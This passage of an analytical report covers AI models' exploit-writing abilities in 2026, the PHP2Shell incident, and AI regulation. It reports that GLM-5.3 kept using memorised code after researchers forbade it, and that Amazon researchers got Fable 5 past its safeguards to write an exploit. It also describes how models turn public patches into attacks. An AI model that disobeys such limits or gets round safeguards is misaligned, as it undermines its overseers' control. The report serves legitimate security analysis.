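Some of GLM-5.3's success may come from memorised code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used memorised code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to support a finding it had already made. In separate tests, it kept reproducing memorised code after researchers had forbidden this. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this may not distort comparisons between open and closed models much. Memory is also a poor explanation for the browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment, because nobody had reported them before.

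The model is weaker at long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. AISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. This weakness is some reassurance about attacks that a model runs alone, but much less about a skilled criminal who needs an exploit and can manage the rest of the intrusion.

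Published lags also leave out models that the labs have not released. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* cites Epoch's point that closed labs keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, so the true gap is probably wider. That is right about who leads, but the wider gap gives defenders such as hospitals more time to prepare only if the labs let them use the stronger models or share what those models find.

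The companies raising the alarm also have commercial reasons to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and SCMP's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes how restrictions on Claude Fable 5 created an opening for Chinese rivals. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the state of the art. Anthropic wants governments to test such models independently and developers to add safeguards, which would be harder for its open competitors than for Anthropic.

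This is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's judgement that the release "significantly" increased what malicious actors can do, but a weaker reason to doubt the measurements, because Z.ai, CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute also found a large advance. Z.ai had an interest in making the model look strong, and CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a rival, but it would be odd if they all made the same mistake.

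### What open weights are good for

AISI warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a permanent risk, but it also lists the benefits of open models. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. It can also rely on the model staying the same, because the provider cannot change or withdraw it. Users of Claude Fable 5 had no such assurance in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended the model worldwide after the US government decided to block foreign access. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

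Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and would have paid $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices. On the tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro shared with Opus 4.5, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These savings help small security teams and criminals alike.

Z.ai justified GLM-5.3 on defensive grounds. It said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced cyber tools without depending on a few closed providers, and it promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide access for defensive work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, waited weeks for access to Mythos Preview and never got it, which gives the argument some force. A maintainer in his position could run GLM-5.3 without asking anyone. But by then, finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty for most maintainers,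 and a free model that finds more of them does not provide the people to write, test and install the patches.

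## Firefox and PHP in autumn 2026, and the race to patch

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Working out an attack from a patch used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to update. In autumn 2026, researchers got GLM-5.3 to do this for Firefox in under two days. In the same weeks, news leaked of two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, and attackers made millions of attempts to exploit them. Few of those attempts are known to have succeeded, and people disagree about how reassuring that is.

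### How a patch gives away the flaw

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them and work out what flaw the update fixed. Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an N-day, to distinguish it from a zero-day. Attackers can use an N-day against anyone who has not yet updated.

Open-source projects give attackers extra time because their developers usually work in public, so a fix can be visible for weeks before users get the version that contains it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. The median wait between the public fix and the release was 19 days. This wait is part of the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users' machines. Microsoft publishes Windows fixes only when it ships them, so the patch gap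 for Windows is the time customers take to install them.

Filters can also reveal a flaw. When a large network starts blocking a new kind of attack, anyone can send it test requests and see which ones it blocks, as Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains. Fastly sells such filters and was criticising another company for switching one on early, but the point is still valid.

Xiao's team at Anthropic gave the 18 Firefox fixes to several Claude models. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, and the best of the other models built two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took less than an hour, when users would still have had to wait 18 days for the repaired browser. Given 21 Windows flaws and no source code, Mythos Preview built eight exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to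 be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of those. The Firefox tests ran the browser's engine by itself, without the other protections of a complete browser, so a real attack would have been harder.

### GLM-5.3 against Firefox

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview away from attackers, but since August anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3, which writes exploits about as well. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the complete Firefox browser.

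The test covered the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information an outsider could have known on the release day, including fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet shipped. In all six cases, it produced a web page that could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. Criminals could use such a page to steal saved passwords. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and one took only 12 hours.

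An attacker starting from nothing would have to spend more than $1,000. The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in all, because the researchers first had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests. But a criminal group could spread that cost over many attacks, and others could avoid most of it if someone published a similar set-up.

The six successes are also less independent than they look. A flaw learned from a public fix was not enough to get past Firefox's other protections, so all the attacks on the most recent versions also used the same second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect this to make similar attacks harder.

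Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, though the researchers also spent about $100,000 on them. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same.

Both browsers now ship updates every week. Mozilla released its smaller Firefox updates monthly until earlier in 2026. A fix that becomes public just after one weekly release still waits seven days for the next, which leaves five days to an attacker whose model needs 48 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would remove most of the time between a fix becoming public and its release, but it would make review harder for open-source projects, which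 rely on outsiders to check changes.

### PHP2Shell, day by day

PHP runs on web servers, where it builds pages and handles logins. About 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known use it. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a server without a password.

Two teams found them with the help of AI. Calif, a Californian security firm, reported its findings to the PHP maintainers on 11 August, and Google's security company Wiz followed on 24 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. OpenAI had independently traced the problem to the same cause as Calif. The maintainers had known about the underlying weakness for two years but had not treated it as urgent, and they had struggled to find a fix that would not break other people's add-ons, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals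 bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The maintainers planned to release the fix on 22 October. They gave it in advance to companies that distribute PHP, which agreed to keep it secret until a set time (an embargo). The plan failed on 20 October. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from the PHP Foundation's account, as summarised in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* and in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

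| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
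| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fix |
| 23 October | Attackers begin the first campaign known to have succeeded |
| 26 October | CISA confirms that attackers are using the flaws |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant had heard from a contact that there was no embargo, and later apologised. The numbers contained no technical details. Chainguard's release was more serious, because it let attackers study the fix more than six hours before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision and said he had talked to several other researchers first.

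None of these mistakes explains the attempt on 17 October. Amazon found it only on the day of the release, while searching old records. The request came through a commercial anonymising network, so Amazon thinks an attacker was responsible, but it doesn't know how that person learned of the flaws. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had each found the problem independently, so someone else could have too. An earlier, unnoticed leak is just as plausible.

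Some organisations took their websites down until they could install the fix, including London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and the Australian agency whose site carried the official advice on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that could not patch to go offline.

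### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total soon reached millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

Such counts exaggerate the danger. Fastly recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws by midday on 22 October, and about a third of the traffic was labelled by its senders as harmless checking. Defenders also shared two patterns for recognising the attack, but in an hour of traffic that Fastly examined, more than 98 percent of the matches to each pattern came from an older, unrelated campaign.

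The security company Dream documented the first confirmed break-ins. Attackers scanned 19,000 firewalls and identified 240 vulnerable ones in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that they got into 24 of them and then into an internal server. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, where the attackers stole login credentials. They also relied on a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Dream suspects a Chinese operation because of the language of the prompts, the timing and the choice of countries, but has not named a group.

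From 30 October, attackers also used the PHP flaws against gateways made by the security company Check Point, and some installed destructive tools. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks withdrew their claim that attackers had used PHP to break into a European government. By mid-November, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, although others may come to light.

PHP2Shell is hard to use because an attack that works on one server usually fails on the next, where the PHP version or the settings differ. Dream's attackers chose a single product, so their targets were similar, but they still failed nine times out of ten.

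### The versions that nobody supports

The official releases of 21 October covered PHP 8.2 and later. At the time, 73 percent of installations ran versions that no longer received updates, according to Tom's Hardware. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) shows that the security team supplied minimal fixes for three old versions, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, to people able to build the software themselves. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that volunteers did much of the patching work. One of them, the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, helped provide updates for old versions.

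A week later, most PHP services that revealed their version still appeared to be unpatched. Censys, which scans the internet, found 32.5 million on a vulnerable version and 11.2 million on a repaired one, as Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports. Another 60 million did not reveal their version. Patching peaked on 22 and 23 October and then dropped sharply. Some of the services counted as vulnerable were probably safe, because Linux distributors often add a fix without changing the version number.

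Wiz's figures look better. The number of exposed machines fell by about 67 percent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one, according to the security company Hacktron. The figures probably differ because each company sees different machines, and organisations that use a security service are likely to patch faster than the rest of the internet.

Many owners did not know they had PHP. The firewalls that Dream's attackers entered use it only for their administration pages. By 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

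On 19 November PHP released fixes for 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The security firm Depthfirst had found one of these with AI models. On the same day, more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers counted by Censys still lacked the October fix, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports.

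### Which models could adapt the attack

If the attack has to be adapted to each server, a model that can adapt it would remove the main obstacle. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested whether five models could do this. Each started with a working exploit for one kind of server and had to make it work on another, an isolated copy of the software behind Wikipedia. The models could reach the target only over the web, as a real attacker would.

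| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |

Hacktron suggests this gap is one reason mass break-ins did not follow, since attackers mostly have only open models. Its other explanation is that stolen data is hard to sell and hackers can go to prison.

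The test covered one target, with one reported result per model, so it is weak evidence about open models in general. The result also seems to conflict with GLM-5.3's six successes against Firefox. The results probably differ because an attacker can install the same Firefox as the victim and practise on it for as long as necessary, but has to guess how somebody else's server is set up. Open models may therefore threaten browsers, phones and other mass-produced software before they threaten servers that each owner has configured differently. Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models to narrow.

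### A mean of minus seven days

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarizes the annual report of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It puts the mean time attackers take to start using a flaw at minus seven days. The figure is negative because many attacks begin before a patch exists. In 2018 it was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

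This mean covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, and early attacks on a minority of them can make it negative. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, four of them 40 days before the patch and six of them 15 days after it. The mean is (4 × −40 + 6 × 15) / 10, or −7 days, even though attackers used most of the flaws after the patch. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, attackers exploited 0.8 percent of disclosed flaws in 2025. At that rate, for the ten exploited flaws there would be another 1,240 with no known attacks.

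The annual report draws on Mandiant (2026) investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, which are unlikely to be typical of all attacks. Time to exploit also depends on which events mark the start and end. For PHP2Shell, it is minus four days if measured to the attempt on Amazon's decoy, and plus two days if measured to the first campaign known to have worked.

Faster patching cannot help against an attack that comes before the patch. Owners can reduce that risk by keeping administration pages off the public internet, which would have protected the firewalls that Dream's attackers entered. Speed matters a great deal when attackers learn of a flaw from the patch. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart on the eleventh day. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast, since many businesses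 take weeks or months. Even so, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of the devices received the update.

Attackers often don't need to be fast. Plex, whose software lets people stream films from a home computer, fixed four flaws in early August. A researcher published a description of them on 16 October, and attacks began the next day. Users had more than two months to update before the attacks, slightly longer than hospitals had before WannaCry in 2017.

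### What attackers do with AI

In spring 2025, AI was still little use for this kind of work. The security company Forescout tested more than 50 models between February and April, and all 16 open-source ones did badly. On the harder of two exploit-writing tasks, 93 percent of the models failed. Experienced criminals on underground forums were sceptical too, and Forescout saw no clear evidence that attackers were using models to find and exploit new flaws reliably, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*.

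In its report on 2025, Mandiant still described AI as an emerging threat and advised defenders to master the fundamentals. Attackers most often got in through exploits that year. Deceiving staff in live conversation, often by telephone, had risen to second place, and it requires no coding skill.

By October 2026 attackers were using AI. Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the systems of the group that had broken into the firewalls, along with hacking tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. But Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Programmers now widely use such tools, so finding them on a hacker's computer does not show that the attack would have failed without them.

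The traffic evidence is just as ambiguous. Fastly saw one PHP tool go from version 4.0 to version 7.2 in about eleven hours, which looks like the pace of AI-assisted programming, but Fastly could not tell whether AI had written any of the tools. Many of the exploits published in the first days did not work reliably. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security called a lot of them "vibe coded", meaning that someone had asked a model to write the program and had not checked it carefully.

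Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, expects the time between a patch and a working exploit to keep shrinking because AI tools let less skilled people write exploits, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. The experiments support that forecast better than the known attacks do. There is so far much clearer evidence of defenders using AI for such work than of attackers doing so, since Calif and Wiz both used models to find the PHP flaws.

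### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before the PHP leak, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the alarm over Mythos had been a mistake. GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's abilities, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. There would have been more incidents, but they would have looked like existing trends speeding up rather than a new kind of danger.

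Others had expected much worse. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would get zero-days for nearly all software.

On 30 October, after the flood of flaws that people had begun to call Black October, Lambert (2026) revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* The article largely stands by the claim, though Lambert admits to being nervous about it and to having no expertise in security. Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and finds Mowshowitz's prediction fairly reasonable. So far, Lambert writes, the chaos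 has been confined to people who run large digital products. The Firefox experiment also shows that an attacker who finds an exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

The October evidence supports Lambert against the most extreme forecasts. Public infrastructure did not collapse, and the confirmed PHP break-ins numbered in the dozens. But GLM-5.3 is an imperfect stand-in for a leaked Mythos. Its weights came out in late August, after defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos and similar models to fix flaws. Defenders would not have had that time if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 is also weaker at long attacks, and in Hacktron's test it failed where a later version of Mythos succeeded.

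Wiblin and Anthropic gave no date or amount of damage that would prove them wrong, so neither a quiet September nor a noisy October shows whether they were right. Wiblin was also talking about criminals and states getting the model itself. October's worst known attack instead exploited flaws that researchers had found with a closed model and reported responsibly, and it succeeded because device owners had left their administration pages exposed.

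### The five dates

| | Turning Firefox fixes into attacks | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted capability | By June 2026, with Mythos Preview | 11 August 2026, when Calif reported its attack |
| General availability | Late August 2026, with GLM-5.3's weights | 21 October 2026, with the fix |
| First misuse | No known attack | Attempt on 17 October; successful campaign from 23 October |
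| Defence in place | Weekly updates, with a gap of several days; second flaw repaired on 27 October | Fix from 21 October; over half of exposed servers without it on 19 November |
| Rule in force | None that sets how quickly a browser maker must ship a fix | 29 October, for US federal agencies only |

PHP's preparation time was 71 days, but for most of it only the maintainers, the researchers and a few companies knew there was anything to prepare for. The exposure window opened four days before the fix, and by 19 November it had been open for at least 33 days on servers that still lacked the fix.

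## The EU AI Act and United States action on AI, and how long rules take

When news of PHP2Shell leaked in October 2026, only US federal agencies had a legal deadline for fixing it. By then, governments had spent years on general AI laws. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021, and its rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will not apply until August 2028. American states passed narrower laws in a year or two. The fastest government action was a US Commerce Department order that blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models three days after their release.

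### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, put most of the duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left nearly everything else alone. General-purpose models, which can write both poems and software, did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended use. Member governments had begun to discuss these models before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the position they agreed a week later postponed the details. The European Parliament then added duties for these models to its own version.

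| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | Member governments agree their position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
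| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of those models | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products apply | 87 |

Political negotiations took the first 31 months. Governments argued about the definition of AI, the list of high-risk uses and police use of facial recognition. In November 2023, with a deal close, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Checking, translating, voting on and publishing the text took another eight months. Legislators then gave model developers a year to prepare, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could fine them. So half of the 63 months came after negotiators had agreed on what the law would require.

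Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The exemption for open-source models

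The Act sets fewer requirements for developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Outsiders can test a model using its published weights, but can learn little from them about how the developer trained it.

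Models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is hard for outsiders to check. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that about 40 billion of GLM-5.3's parameters are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text, or 240 billion in total, so the model would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. Leading developers train on roughly that many tokens, and Z.ai's later training also counts, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that is below it, but only after someone notices the danger.

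GLM-5.3 may not count as open source under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which reject licences that restrict users by their scale. According to IlSoftware.it, the model's licence requires some large hosting companies to undergo a security review by Z.ai.

The Commission does not approve models before release, whatever GLM-5.3's legal status. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

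### The postponement

The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards, many of which did not exist yet. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the duties.

Legislators separated these amendments from a larger package and hurried them through so that the new dates would take effect before the old one arrived, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament and the member governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date.

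Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, border control and critical infrastructure, got 16 more months, and high-risk AI inside products got 12. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the other changes, including a ban on sexual deepfake tools from December 2026. The dates for general-purpose models did not change. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, was still due to take up its full enforcement role on 2 August, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

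The amendments took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. They were much easier to agree on because few companies object to having more time, and the approaching deadline gave legislators their own reason to avoid delay.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued a developer whose model caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill less than eight months after its introduction, on 29 September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their cost rather than by how people used them and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

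In June 2025, a group of experts that Newsom had asked for advice published a report recommending more transparency and incident reporting. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, follows much of that advice. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not let the state stop a release.

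New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Republicans in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force on state AI laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury (2026) also describes a bipartisan draft bill, released around the time of the White House's June order on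 AI, that would temporarily override some state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 continues to apply unless Congress or a court overturns it.

### The White House framework

Federal action on new models has mostly relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. Trump signed an order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it was a response to that model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Under the order, a developer may let officials examine its strongest models ahead of their release, for 30 days at most. An early draft allowed 90 days, and the companies wanted 14. The White House nearly issued the order some weeks earlier, but pulled back after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president to warn that it would slow American companies in their race with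 China.

Three agencies had 60 days to write a classified test of models' cyber skills and set the score at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Officials finished the framework in August. They had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not tell which models it covered.

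On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. No Chinese developer signed it. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor and a board committee to receive the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply.

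The government's testers have been quick. CAISI finished its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published its findings nine days later. But CAISI has no power to block a model, and by then anyone who wanted GLM-5.2 could have downloaded it.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern.

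Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 just as foreign users did, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could also write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can repeat the test on public models, and the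 government did not publish evidence against it.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a regulation needs. Just Security notes that Commerce already had this power but had never used it so broadly.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. Under a second rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export.

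The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version computers run, which the rules still exclude. Commerce had weakened its position in May 2025 by cancelling a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list. A technology company sued on 23 June.

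Three days later Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In the withdrawal letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as the reason that Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but stopped more harmless programming requests.

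The directive lasted 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on the fifth day, and the directive did not apply to them. An export licence works on a company that can switch a model off. Reddie notes that open-weight models had avoided such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked OpenAI in the same month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI objected to this becoming normal practice.

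### China's rules and Z.ai

China regulated chatbots much faster than Europe did. Its regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. European duties for the same kind of model took effect 32 months after the release. The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out content that the government considers illegal and may need a security assessment before launch.

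Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu AI, warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Those rules mostly cover what chatbots tell people in China, and they do not suit model weights that foreigners download from an American website. Z.ai itself decided to wait two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

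Tech Policy Press argues that the Chinese government can stop the country's companies from publishing weights, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That may change. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

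In summer 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to Compliance Week. But at a July conference, the heads of Chinese labs reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Any discouragement did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

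### Which rules applied on two dates

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. These were the main binding rules on each date:

| Rule | Whom it binds | 7 April: Mythos Preview | End of August: GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers who offer such models in the EU | Duties in force, but no fines yet; unclear whether a preview for selected partners counted | Duties in force, with fines possible since 2 August |
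| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Bound Anthropic | Probably did not bind Z.ai |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| US export directive | Anthropic only | Did not exist | Lifted on 30 June |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services in mainland China | Did not apply | Applied to Z.ai's chatbot; no known ban on publishing weights |
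| Laws against hacking | Anyone who breaks into a computer | In force | In force |

None of these rules required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview or prevented Z.ai from publishing the weights of a model with a similar ability to write exploits. The Commission gained its power to fine developers 12 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but it could have imposed a fine only after the release.

### The case for slow law

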